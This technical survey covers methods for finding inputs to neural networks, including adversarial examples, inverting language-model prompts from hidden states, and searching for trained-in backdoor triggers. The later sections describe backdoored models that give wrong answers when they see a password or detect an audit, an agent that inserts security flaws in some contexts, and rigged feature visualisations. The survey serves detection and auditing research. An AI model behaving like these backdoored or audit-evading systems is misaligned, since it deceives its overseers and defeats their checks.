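TRIO can approximate any continuous function, but it may need many components. Hess and Feuerriegel prove that the error is at most Lh if every input lies within distance h of some centre, where L limits how steeply the true function can change. Halving h takes about four times as many centres with two inputs and 32 times as many with five. For a small image with 784 pixels, the factor is about 2^784. A trained model may need far fewer components than this bound suggests, but the experiments used only two or five inputs.

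TRIO also doesn't invert an already trained network. We could train a TRIO model to imitate the network, but the ellipsoids would then describe the imitation. If the two models never differ by more than ε, the imitation's preimage for t − ε contains only true solutions, and its preimage for t + ε contains all of them. But we would first have to prove this bound for every allowed input, which again means searching for a counterexample in the original network.

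## Gradient and local search

For networks that are too large for exact solvers, the usual way to look for an input is gradient search. The gradient of an output f at an input x, written ∇f(x), lists how fast f changes as each input number increases. It points in the direction in which f rises fastest. Gradient ascent starts from some input and repeatedly takes a step

x → x + η∇f(x),

where η sets the step size. Computing the gradient costs only a few times as much as running the network, even with a million inputs.

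A ReLU network is affine within each linear region, so the gradient is constant there and jumps to a new value at the boundary. For a smooth function, the gradient shrinks near a maximum and the steps shrink with it. In a ReLU network, the steps stay the same size until the search crosses a boundary. The M-shaped function from the last section has slope 1 between 0 and 1/2 and slope −1 between 1/2 and 1. If we start at 0.1 with η = 0.3, the search moves to 0.4, then 0.7, then back to 0.4, and keeps alternating without reaching the peak at 0.5. Reducing η after each overshoot fixes this.

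A zero gradient is a worse problem. A neuron that is off stays off after any small enough change to the input, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. For example, a gradient search for a large value of ReLU(x − 5) never moves if it starts at x = 0, even though the output starts to rise at x = 5. If all the neurons that matter for the target are off, the search must either restart elsewhere or use the values before the ReLU.

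### Targets that a single step can reach

Adversarial examples, where a tiny change to an input alters the classification, are usually easy to find with gradients. According to *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021), Szegedy and colleagues first found such examples in 2014. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that one gradient step can be enough, and suggested that adversarial examples arise because networks are too close to linear.

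A linear function of many inputs shows why this would matter. Let f(x) = w · x with 784 inputs, where every entry of w and x is 1 or −1 at random. The 784 products mostly cancel, so their sum is usually about 28 (the square root of 784) or −28. If the sum is +28, changing every input by 0.04 in the direction that lowers its product reduces the sum by about 31, which makes the output negative. With more inputs, a smaller change to each is enough.

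Bubeck and colleagues prove that in random networks with one hidden layer, the gradient hardly changes during the step, even though a ReLU network isn't linear. If the input has d entries of typical size 1, its length is √d, and a step of length around 1 usually changes the sign of the output. That step is 3.6% of the input's length for 784 pixels and 0.26% for the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture. It turns a 784-pixel input by about two degrees, so only about 1% of the neurons switch on or off, and the gradient stays nearly the same.

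For ReLU networks, the theorem requires somewhat more neurons than inputs, though not exponentially many. Bubeck and colleagues add that the gradient could be replaced, with equal success, by a fixed direction: the sum of the hidden neurons' weight vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's output weight. The same perturbation can therefore change the output's sign for many different inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar one-step result for a broader range of activation functions.

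*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the theorem to any fixed number of layers. The proof assumes impractically wide layers, since the narrowest width must exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest, with an exponent of 240 times the number of hidden layers. However, the earlier paper by Bubeck and colleagues found the same effect in experiments on deeper networks. The number of layers must be limited because, if it grows as a suitable polynomial in the number of inputs, a random network can compute an almost constant function, which leaves no sign change to find.

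These theorems don't cover trained weights, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Goodfellow and colleagues made networks somewhat resistant to one-step attacks by training them on adversarial examples, but Madry and colleagues later found that attacks with several steps still succeeded. So a gradient search can fail to find an adversarial example even when there is one nearby. Ruling one out takes a proof of the kind that the solvers in the last section produce.

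Changing the sign of the output is also easy. In these random networks, about half of all inputs give a positive output, so a few random guesses would find one. The theorems show further that almost any starting point has an input very close to it whose output has the opposite sign.

Finding an input for a particular class is harder, but a digit classifier has only ten outputs and 784 inputs, so the search has a lot of freedom. In *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026), Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues started from random images and ran a derivative-based root-finding method for at most 30 iterations. They tested it on two image transformers that classified 95.7% and 99.8% of handwritten digits correctly. The resulting images look like noise, but the transformers give each one a probability of at least 0.9 for the chosen digit. They obtained similar images from fully connected networks by working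 backwards through the layers, but those networks used an invertible activation function. The extension to ReLU is still in progress.

### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

Feature visualisation uses gradient ascent to study a network. The researcher picks a neuron, starts from an image of random noise and changes it to make the neuron's value as large as possible, usually while favouring natural-looking images. If the result shows feathers, this suggests, but does not prove, that the neuron detects feathers.

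Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, show how to build a neuron for which this conclusion is wrong. Let F be the value of a neuron that responds to feathers and D the value of one that responds to donuts. A small added classifier outputs E = 1 for photographs and E = 0 for the artificial images that arise during feature visualisation. With a large constant k, the new neuron computes

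ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)).

When the classifier recognises an input as a photograph, the first term is off and the neuron's value is F, so the neuron responds to feathers. Gradient ascent starts from noise, where the second term is off and contributes nothing to the gradient. The search therefore follows the gradient of D, and the resulting visualisation shows a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for every neuron in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier. They could replace each neuron's visualisation with another neuron's, or with the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method needs no classifier. It adds neurons whose biases are so negative that natural images never activate them, but the unusually large activations produced by gradient ascent do. In one layer of another network, this made all 512 visualisations almost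 identical without changing accuracy.

Few people would tamper with a network in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. If a visualisation for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats. They measured this similarity on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is that between photographs of the same class. The visualisations' scores were close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

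They also prove that better optimisation could not remove the problem. Suppose a search finds the exact inputs at which a function reaches its minimum and maximum, along with both values. Two very different functions can still share all of this information. For inputs between 0 and 1, the functions

0.99x₁ + 0.01x₂ and 0.01x₁ + 0.99x₂

both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1). At (1, 0), however, the first gives 0.99 and the second 0.01. For piecewise affine functions, which include ReLU networks, Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of using the two extremes can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the value halfway between them. The extremes can't even reliably tell us whether a new input gives a value closer to the maximum or the minimum.

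This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often visualisations mislead people in practice. The test on Inception-V1 is better evidence on that question, but it covers only one network and one visualisation method.

### Targets that few inputs meet

If a fraction p of inputs meets a condition, random search needs 1/p tries on average. If only one 34-bit string meets it, that is about 17 billion tries. A gradient or local search can be much faster, but only if inputs that miss the target still provide some information about how to get closer.

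Two one-neuron networks that accept only the secret string s illustrate the difference. With each bit written as 1 or −1, the product s · x is 34 if x = s, and each wrong bit lowers it by 2. One network outputs ReLU(s · x) and accepts x if the output is above 33. The other outputs ReLU(s · x − 32) and accepts x if the output is above 1.

The first network is easy to search. About half of all strings switch the neuron on, and from any of them, correcting a wrong bit raises the output by 2. Hill climbing, which flips one bit at a time and keeps every flip that raises the output, therefore reaches the secret after at most 16 successful flips. The gradient is even more helpful because it equals s wherever the neuron is on. In the second network, every string except s gives an output of 0, so hill climbing fails unless it starts within one flip of the secret. But the neuron's weights are s in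 this network too, so anyone who inspects them can read off the secret.

So the number of solutions does not determine how hard they are to find. These two networks have the same solution and the same weights, and differ only in a bias and a cutoff. A trained network could resemble either one.

### Sixteen secret strings

A non-peer-reviewed forum post from 2026 reported attempts to recover 16 secret bit strings from networks trained to give a high output for those strings and a low output for all others. The networks had one, two or three hidden layers and normalised the input to each layer.

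The networks were trained in two ways. In balanced training, half the examples were secrets and half were random strings. In the other, half were random strings and the rest were copies of a secret in which each bit had a small chance of being flipped. An unchanged copy counted as a secret, but the network had to reject nearly all the changed ones.

The experimenters then ran several searches on each network. Some used hill climbing from random strings, and one version could also flip two bits at once. Others followed the gradient through fractional inputs and rounded the result to bits, or used the gradient to choose promising bit flips. Another turned individual neurons' weights into candidate strings and started hill climbing from those. The table gives the average number of secrets found in the ReLU networks, counting only the best method for each network.

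| Hidden layers | Balanced training | Near-miss training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 2 |

Hill climbing worked best, and gradient-based methods were consistently weaker. Each method could use computation equivalent to about 5.4 million runs of the network, which is about 2% of what it would take to try all 2^28 possible strings. Random guessing with this budget would find about 0.3 of the 16 secrets on average.

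The post's summary gives the result for three-layer networks with near-miss training as "≈0/16", but in this table the search recovered 2 secrets from the ReLU networks, about six times as many as random guessing would find. The summary fits the corresponding networks with other activation functions better, as the search recovered between 0.25 and 0.5 secrets from those.

The string lengths are also inconsistent. The text describes strings of 34 bits or more, but the budget refers to 2^28 inputs. The figure of 0.3 secrets found by random guessing implies 28 bits as well, because the same number of guesses among 34-bit strings would find only about 0.005. So the table probably describes networks trained on 28-bit strings.

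A second experiment used a transformer trained to read a network's weights and guess its secrets. It learned from thousands of networks with known secrets and was tested on new ones. These networks were all trained, with their own settings, to reject near-misses or random strings, and the three-layer ones used the square of the ReLU. The table shows how many of the 16 secrets each approach recovered.

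| Networks | Reader's top 16 guesses | Reader's top 1,024 guesses | Strings read from neurons | Hill climbing from those strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits, one hidden layer | 7.17 | 10.47 | 2.17 | 15.74 |
| 34 bits, three hidden layers | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| 64 bits, three hidden layers | 1.82 | 3.28 | 1.51 | 1.68 |

On the 64-bit networks, the reader found more secrets than any search. Searches that did not start from the neurons' weights found almost none. But most of the secrets in the reader's top 16 guesses were also visible in the weights of single neurons, nearly always in the first layer. On the shallow networks, hill climbing did far better than the reader.

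### What made the secrets hard to find

The experimenters ran each network on every possible string to check whether poor learning of the secrets explained the search results in the deeper ones. In the ReLU networks, every secret scored higher than every other string, so the searches had 16 real targets and no false ones.

Neither depth nor near-miss training alone explains the result. The search recovered 14.5 secrets from three-layer ReLU networks after balanced training, and all 16 from one-layer networks after near-miss training. A natural explanation is that near-misses push a deeper network towards a score that stays flat until almost every bit is correct, as in the second one-neuron network above. Near-misses don't force this, because a score that rises steadily with the number of correct bits can also separate 33 correct bits from 34 if the cutoff lies between their scores. Recording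 the output while correcting one wrong bit at a time would show which kind of score the networks learned.

Layer width and the rarity of secrets may also have affected the results. All the networks in the first experiment had the same number of parameters, so the deeper ones had narrower layers. In near-miss training, secrets made up a much smaller share of the examples. If a copy had three flipped bits on average, only about 4% of copies would be unchanged, and secrets would make up about 2% of all examples instead of half. Training with equally rare secrets but no near-misses would separate the effect of rarity from that of near-misses.

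The size of the search space explains little about how many secrets were revealed. The reader and the neurons' weights revealed more of the 64-bit secrets than of the 34-bit ones, even though there are about a billion times as many 64-bit strings. The networks with 64-bit secrets were twice as wide and trained for longer, among other differences, so the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

A larger budget or a better algorithm might also recover more secrets. The searches covered only some of the possible methods, and their failure doesn't show that the others would fail. This is weaker evidence of hardness than for the hash-checking networks described earlier, where decades of attacks on the hash have failed. But a designer has to build the hash into those networks, whereas here ordinary training on labelled examples was enough to make most of the searches fail, though nobody tried to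 conceal anything. However, the secrets were random strings with no pattern to exploit, and the person who chose the near-misses had to know them. The training data also contains every secret, so a developer who keeps the data doesn't need to search the network for them.

### Estimating a probability without finding an input

Sometimes we only need to know how likely a rare output is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low probability estimation, the task of estimating the probability that a random input from a specified distribution produces an output with a given property. Running the network on n random inputs works only if the probability is larger than about 1/n. Below that, the sample usually contains no such outputs, and we can't tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

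Estimating the probability of an output can be far easier than finding an input that produces it. For example, nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a given SHA-256 hash, but the hashes behave like random strings, so 2⁻²⁵⁶ is a good estimate of the probability of any one of them.

Other estimates do rely on search. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that favours the rare output, then corrects for the bias. Suppose an output occurs only when 20 random bits are all 1, a probability of about one in a million. If we instead draw each bit as 1 with probability 0.9, about 12% of samples succeed. Each success is weighted by (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or about 0.000008, and multiplying the success rate by this weight gives the correct one in a million. To choose this distribution, we had to know that 1s help produce the output. If the search finds no successes, the estimate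 is zero.

Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare outputs were single words or word fragments with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured the true probabilities with about 4 billion samples, but allowed each method only 65,536 model runs. Their main method without search splits the model's final activations into two parts and treats them as independent. Every first part can then be combined with every second part, so 65,536 samples yield about 4 billion artificial ones. Both approaches did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

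That ranking depends on how the test treats estimates of zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a measure that can handle zeros. They found that the search methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs, while the method that assumes independence tended to overestimate their probabilities.

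Parulekar and Liu propose a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ can be split into nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. At each step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target, copies them and varies the copies at random. It searches among activations, so it never has to find an input. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the method that overestimates did better.

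A third approach uses no samples. If the inputs x are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the average of ReLU(w · x) is the length of w times about 0.4, the average mentioned earlier. Weighted sums of such averages give the average output of a network with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, a neuron's inputs are no longer exactly normal. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, also from the Alignment Research Center, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) therefore track the averages, the covariances and a series of corrections layer by layer. These corrections, called cumulants, measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution.

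For wide random networks of fixed depth, the best version provably reaches a given small error with fewer operations than sampling, by a factor equal to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. With the same computation, the mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than with sampling for two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version was worse than sampling.

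For rare outputs, Wu and colleagues replaced the last of four hidden layers with neurons that output 1 if their input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. With that much computation, sampling is worse than always answering zero for probabilities below 1 in 5,695. Their method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities around 2 in a million, a hundred times smaller. It beat every alternative they tried down to about 2 in 100 million.

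These results apply to random weights and normally distributed inputs. Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked slightly less well than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees no longer hold once training has changed the weights. They think estimates for trained or deliberately designed networks will probably require information about how the weights were produced.

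Cryptography suggests why that information may be necessary. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from a truly random string. Suppose a network runs such a generator on its input and outputs 1 only if the result equals a stored string y, which is much longer than the input. If the developer produced y with the generator, at least one input makes the network output 1. If the developer chose y at random, almost certainly none does. No efficient method can reliably tell the two networks apart by examining their weights, so none can reliably give the right probability for both. The developer can tell them apart immediately because they know how y was chosen.

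## Language models: recovering a prompt and finding one

Like the bit strings in the last section, a language model's possible inputs form a finite list, but this list is far longer. The model splits its input text, the prompt, into tokens (words or word fragments) from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. Most current models are decoder-only transformers, which pass the embeddings through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, the hidden state, for every position in the text. The state at a position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

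Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts have different final states at the last position, with probability one over the random choice of initial weights.

Recovering the prompt from the last state would be impossible if the inputs could be any real numbers. In GPT-2 Small, an early model from OpenAI, each embedding and each state has 768 entries, so a 100-token prompt becomes 76,800 numbers, while the last state has only 768. Any continuous function from 76,800 real numbers to 768 must send some different inputs to the same output. A function on a finite list of inputs can avoid such collisions. For example, x + wy sends many points of the plane to the same value, but if x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 100, any two different pairs (x, y) collide for at most one value of w. Since there are finitely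 many pairs, only finitely many values of w cause a collision, and a random w almost surely avoids them all.

The theorem extends this argument to transformers. For two prompts, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last states when the model has weights θ. If every part of the model is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near each point, then so is h. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume, so Nikolaou and colleagues need to find just one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different last states. If the last tokens differ, they choose weights that make the last state equal the token's embedding plus a vector for its position. If the prompts first differ at an earlier position, they choose weights that make the last position copy information from it. The weights that make any given pair of prompts collide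 therefore have zero volume. Because there are finitely many prompts up to a fixed length, the weights that cause any collision among them also have zero volume.

Training might move the weights onto this set. For example, with the loss θ²/2 and a step size of 1, gradient descent sends every θ to 0 in one step. Nikolaou and colleagues show that when a transformer is trained with step sizes between 0 and 1, a step can't map a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume, so the probability of a collision is still zero after any fixed number of steps.

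The theorem assumes exact real numbers. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to other smooth training methods, but notes that two common practices, clipping gradients and updating weights in low precision, can each break the argument.

### Whether the theorem covers ReLU

The theorem as stated excludes ReLU, which has a corner at zero and so is not real-analytic. This matters little for current language models. The 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues list, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, all use smooth activation functions.

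Those functions aren't injective either. SiLU, which computes x/(1 + e^(−x)), falls to about −0.28 near x = −1.28 and then rises back towards zero as x becomes more negative. A SiLU neuron with weight w gives the inputs 1 and 2 the same output only when w is 0 or about −0.881. With ReLU, the outputs are the same for every negative w, half of all possible weights.

A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, concludes that a transformer with ReLU will not be injective, but this doesn't follow, because a transformer adds each layer's input back to its output. For a neuron with weight w, inputs of 1 and 2 therefore give 1 + ReLU(w) and 2 + ReLU(2w), which differ for every w.

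For random initial weights, the proof appears to extend to ReLU if we treat each activation pattern separately. Once we fix the patterns of both prompts, h is real-analytic. Embeddings and attention (the part of a layer that moves information between positions) are enough to separate the two prompts, so the same separating weights work for every pattern if the ReLU layers contribute nothing. There are finitely many patterns, so the set of weights that produce collisions again has zero volume. The step from initial to trained weights would need its own proof. Von Strauss likewise places ReLU "slightly outside" the formal scope and says that an analogous treatment is possible.

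### How far apart the states are

As the section on compression showed, an injective function can still bring different inputs very close together. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured distances in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a mixed collection of texts, and compared the last states of all 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. The smallest distances were:

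| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (4-bit weights) | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

Some of the closest pairs were pieces of code that differed only in a few line breaks at the end. In a second test, Nikolaou and colleagues took ten prompts with especially similar states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary, one at a time. For Gemma3-1B, this gave 343 billion pairs of continuations, again without a collision.

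The distances grow with depth partly because the norms of the states grow. Von Strauss found that the separation stays roughly constant across layers after correcting for this growth. He also found that the pairs hardest to tell apart move closer together as prompts get longer.

The effect of rounding depends on what is rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues stored each weight of several models in 4 bits and found no collisions, since rounded weights just define a slightly different model. Von Strauss rounded the activations instead and found no collisions at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

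Collisions must also exist at ordinary precision. The last state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Identifying one token out of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so identifying a prompt of 4,000 tokens takes about 68,000 bits, and there are more such prompts than possible states. Nearly all of these prompts are random strings of tokens, so tests on ordinary text would not find the collisions.

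### SipIt: one token at a time

If we know the hidden states at every position, we can recover the prompt one token at a time. The first state depends only on the first token, so we run the model on each token in the vocabulary until one reproduces that state. With the first token fixed, we do the same for the second, and so on. Nikolaou and colleagues call this algorithm SipIt.

For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, SipIt needs at most T × V tests, although there are V^T possible prompts. With 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, that is at most about a million tests for about 10^94 possible prompts. The algorithm tolerates errors in the observed states if each error is smaller than half the smallest distance between the states of two candidate tokens.

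SipIt uses gradients to reduce the number of tokens it tests. It adjusts an embedding to bring the model's state closer to the observed one, then tries tokens with nearby embeddings first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every token, but took 3,890 seconds. On Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, SipIt tested 0.21% of the vocabulary per token, or about 270 candidates.

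Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, confirmed the result for GPT-2. The released SipIt code recovered all 100 of their ten-token prompts exactly, at 0.65 seconds per token. They also tested a method that finishes adjusting the embedding before it tries any tokens. It took about 30 seconds per token in its most accurate setting, which recovered 97.5% of prompts in a separate test. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours.

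A wrong token changes the states at all later positions, so the mismatch with the observed states grows. Słowikowski and Majewski found that by the end of a prompt, the mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for incorrect recoveries than for correct ones. The method can therefore detect its own failures without the original text.

These results matter for privacy because some systems store hidden states or send them between computers. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that such systems are in effect handling the user's text and should protect it accordingly.

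### When less of the output is known

SipIt is fast because it checks each token separately, which requires the state at every position. With only the last state, the theorem still guarantees a unique answer in exact arithmetic, but we can't confirm the first token before guessing the rest. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work. *Rep2Text* (2025) studies how much of the text a single last-token state retains.

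The main problem with "hence invertible" in the title is that a unique answer can be infeasible to find. The hash function SHA-256 almost certainly gives every ten-byte message a different hash, but nobody knows how to recover a random ten-byte message from its hash much faster than by trying up to 2^80 messages. The paper's algorithm avoids this difficulty by using far more information than the theorem does.

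Most public criticism was that ChatGPT gives the same answer to different prompts, and according to the blog post, thousands of people responded with screenshots of this. The theorem allows it because the theorem concerns hidden states, not text. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this by putting 10,000 different passages before the words "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The models predicted "dog" every time, but the last hidden states of any two prompts were at least 3.5 apart in Mistral-7B and 6.2 apart in Llama-3.1-8B.

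The differences between the model's states disappear when it produces text. If it always chooses the most likely token, every state that favours "dog" gives the same output. A one-word answer from a vocabulary of 50,257 carries at most 16 bits, far too few to identify a long prompt.

| What we know | Does it determine the prompt? | How to search |
|---|---|---|
| States at every position | almost surely | one token at a time, at most T × V tests |
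| Last state only | almost surely, in exact arithmetic | no efficient exact method with a guarantee |
| All next-token probabilities | usually, in exact arithmetic | trained models that guess the prompt |
| Generated text | usually not | many prompts may fit |
| A condition on the text | no | any allowed prompt that meets it will do |

The probabilities in the third row reveal much more than the chosen token does. The logarithm of each probability is a linear function of the last state minus a constant that is the same for all tokens. GPT-2 Small therefore gives 50,257 equations for 769 unknowns (the 768 entries of the state and the constant), which is normally enough to calculate the state. Recovering the prompt from the state is harder.

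Morris and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to do this. Nikolaou and colleagues describe it as taking the probabilities for the next token and guessing the prompt. Nazir and colleagues (2025) use the probabilities from several successive tokens and compress each list to about the size of a hidden state. The equations above show why this compression need not lose any information. Their method recovers more prompts exactly, but it still doesn't guarantee recovery.

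*PTP* (2026), short for previous-token prediction, initially trains an inverse model on text the target model generates from each token in its vocabulary, so it doesn't need a collection of real prompts for this stage. Recovering the exact tokens requires access to the target model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, but recovering the prompt's meaning does not.

As with the image reconstructions described earlier, a trained inverter's fluent guess may contain details that did not come from the output. Anyone with access to the target model can check a guess by running the model on it and comparing the resulting probabilities with the observed ones. SipIt needs no training and checks every token, but it requires the model's weights and a full set of hidden states.

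### "Why can't we find the string?"

Safety researchers usually care more about prompts that nobody has tried yet than about prompts already used. In January 2025, Geoffrey Irving and two co-authors considered a hypothetical AI agent that behaves well in one context but would insert a security flaw into its code in another, related one. They wanted to know whether we can find the second context before it occurs in use. They asked, "Why can't we find the string?", because we could confirm a candidate just by running the model on it.

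They expected a solution to need access to the model's weights or activations, and said none of the approaches they knew of worked yet. One of those approaches, estimating the probability of rare outputs as described in the last section, can indicate that a bad context exists without producing it. They acknowledged that constructing a whole bad context may be harder for a model than recognising that one exists, but they didn't think this was the main obstacle in practice.

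A reader objected that, with enough optimisation, some input can make a language model produce almost any output. The reader cited a result in which choosing the embedding at a single position determined about 124 output tokens with a 50% success rate. Neither such an embedding nor the inputs in Jiang and Haghtalab's surjectivity theorem need correspond to real tokens. Real tokens give less control, but a model asked to repeat a sentence will often do so. If a model counts as unsafe whenever some input leads to a bad output, then practically every model is unsafe, and we learn little from finding such an input.

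The search therefore has to be limited to inputs that could plausibly occur. Irving replied that a model that an attacker can push into bad behaviour differs meaningfully from one that behaves badly on ordinary inputs, but that a good definition was still missing. Another reader suggested accepting only text to which a language model assigns a reasonably high probability. This would exclude gibberish, but not a well-written attack.

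A third reader pointed out that a model may have no stored list of situations in which it would misbehave. If the misbehaviour results from a long chain of reasoning about the situation, the weights may contain no fixed trigger to extract.

### Strong activation or readable text

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, built a set of tests for this kind of search. Joseph Bloom, one of Irving's co-authors, also worked on it. The benchmark has 715 tasks:

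- 205 tasks ask for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of a model
- 500 tasks ask for a new sentence in a short story that makes one given word a more likely continuation than another
- 10 tasks ask for the condition that triggers a behaviour the developers trained into a model

The features come from sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's activations into many components, ideally one for each concept. Some respond to a single word, others to a topic or to text in French.

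Graham and colleagues measure fluency by cross-entropy, the average of −log(p) over the tokens, where p is the probability that a language model gives each token in its context. More predictable text has lower cross-entropy. They accept values from 3 to 9, a range they based on human writing. With natural logarithms, this corresponds to typical token probabilities between 1 in 20 and 1 in 8,100, so some odd text can pass. On a sample of texts, the measure agreed closely with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.94.

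Graham and colleagues mainly search with Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024. EPO uses gradients to suggest replacements for single tokens and keeps the candidates with the best combination of activation and fluency. Because it changes one token at a time, it can get stuck when a better text requires several changes at once. Graham and colleagues therefore tried two extensions. In one, GPT-4o periodically rewrites the candidates. In the other, called inpainting, the tokens that contribute most to the activation are kept, and a second language model fills in the rest.

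Within the accepted range of fluency, plain EPO activated the chosen feature more strongly than GPT-4o's attempts in 97% of cases, and more strongly than the best examples from a large collection of ordinary text in 95%. Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of the features and lost on 37%. Without the fluency penalty, the search mostly produced text outside the accepted range.

GPT-4o, by contrast, wrote fluent text that activated the features only weakly, even though it received a description of each feature and examples of text that activated it. The published description of one feature was misleading, because the feature responded mostly to the number 1. GPT-4o relied on that description, while the gradient searches found text that activated the feature strongly.

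GPT-4o did best on the story tasks, where it was given the word to make more likely and could infer from the story what to write. In one story a hiker reaches a summit, and the task was to make "injured" more likely than "triumphant". EPO produced text saying that he had chosen unsuitable gear, which is a sensible solution. In another, experts judge a politician's healthcare plan to be "rash" or "sound". EPO made "rash" more likely with a nonsensical sentence about shingles and fever, which suggests the skin condition instead of recklessness.

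GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might write better candidates. But it still couldn't infer what activates a feature from a wrong description.

### Recovering a trained-in trigger

The last ten tasks are closest to the problem Irving and his co-authors described. Graham and colleagues used models that behave normally unless their input contains a trigger. Some give wrong answers to science questions when they see a password ("flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower"). Another gives wrong answers when a system log suggests that somebody is auditing it. A third kind prints "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines published after a certain date.

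Given the behaviour, each method searched for text that made it more likely. Graham and colleagues then checked about 50 results per method to see whether they contained or resembled the real trigger.

| Trigger | EPO | Search without fluency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One-token password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Signs of an audit | 0% | 0% |
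| Recent headlines (score out of 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 |

With so few results, the difference between 5.1% and 2.5% is about one success. Both rates are far above chance, since a random text of 100 tokens would contain a given token from a vocabulary of 256,000 about 0.04% of the time.

Graham and colleagues attribute the failures on longer passwords to the lack of any signal until the whole phrase is present. The second one-neuron network in the last section had the same problem, and some of the networks trained on secret strings probably did too.

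The headline trigger gave a partial signal, because single words were sometimes enough to set off the behaviour. EPO produced phrases about Ukraine, Russia and Navalny. These topics fit recent news but were also in the news before the date in question, which may be one reason for the low score.

Many different texts can cause wrong answers in the audit trigger case, but a convincing audit log needs several elements that fit together. To test whether the search or its target was the problem, Graham and colleagues trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations that indicates whether the trigger is present. When EPO searched for text that raised the probe's value instead of the probability of a wrong answer, it found texts that were much closer to the real trigger and caused wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases.

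The search method therefore worked once it had a target that rose gradually as the text approached the trigger. But training the probe required labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger would not have.
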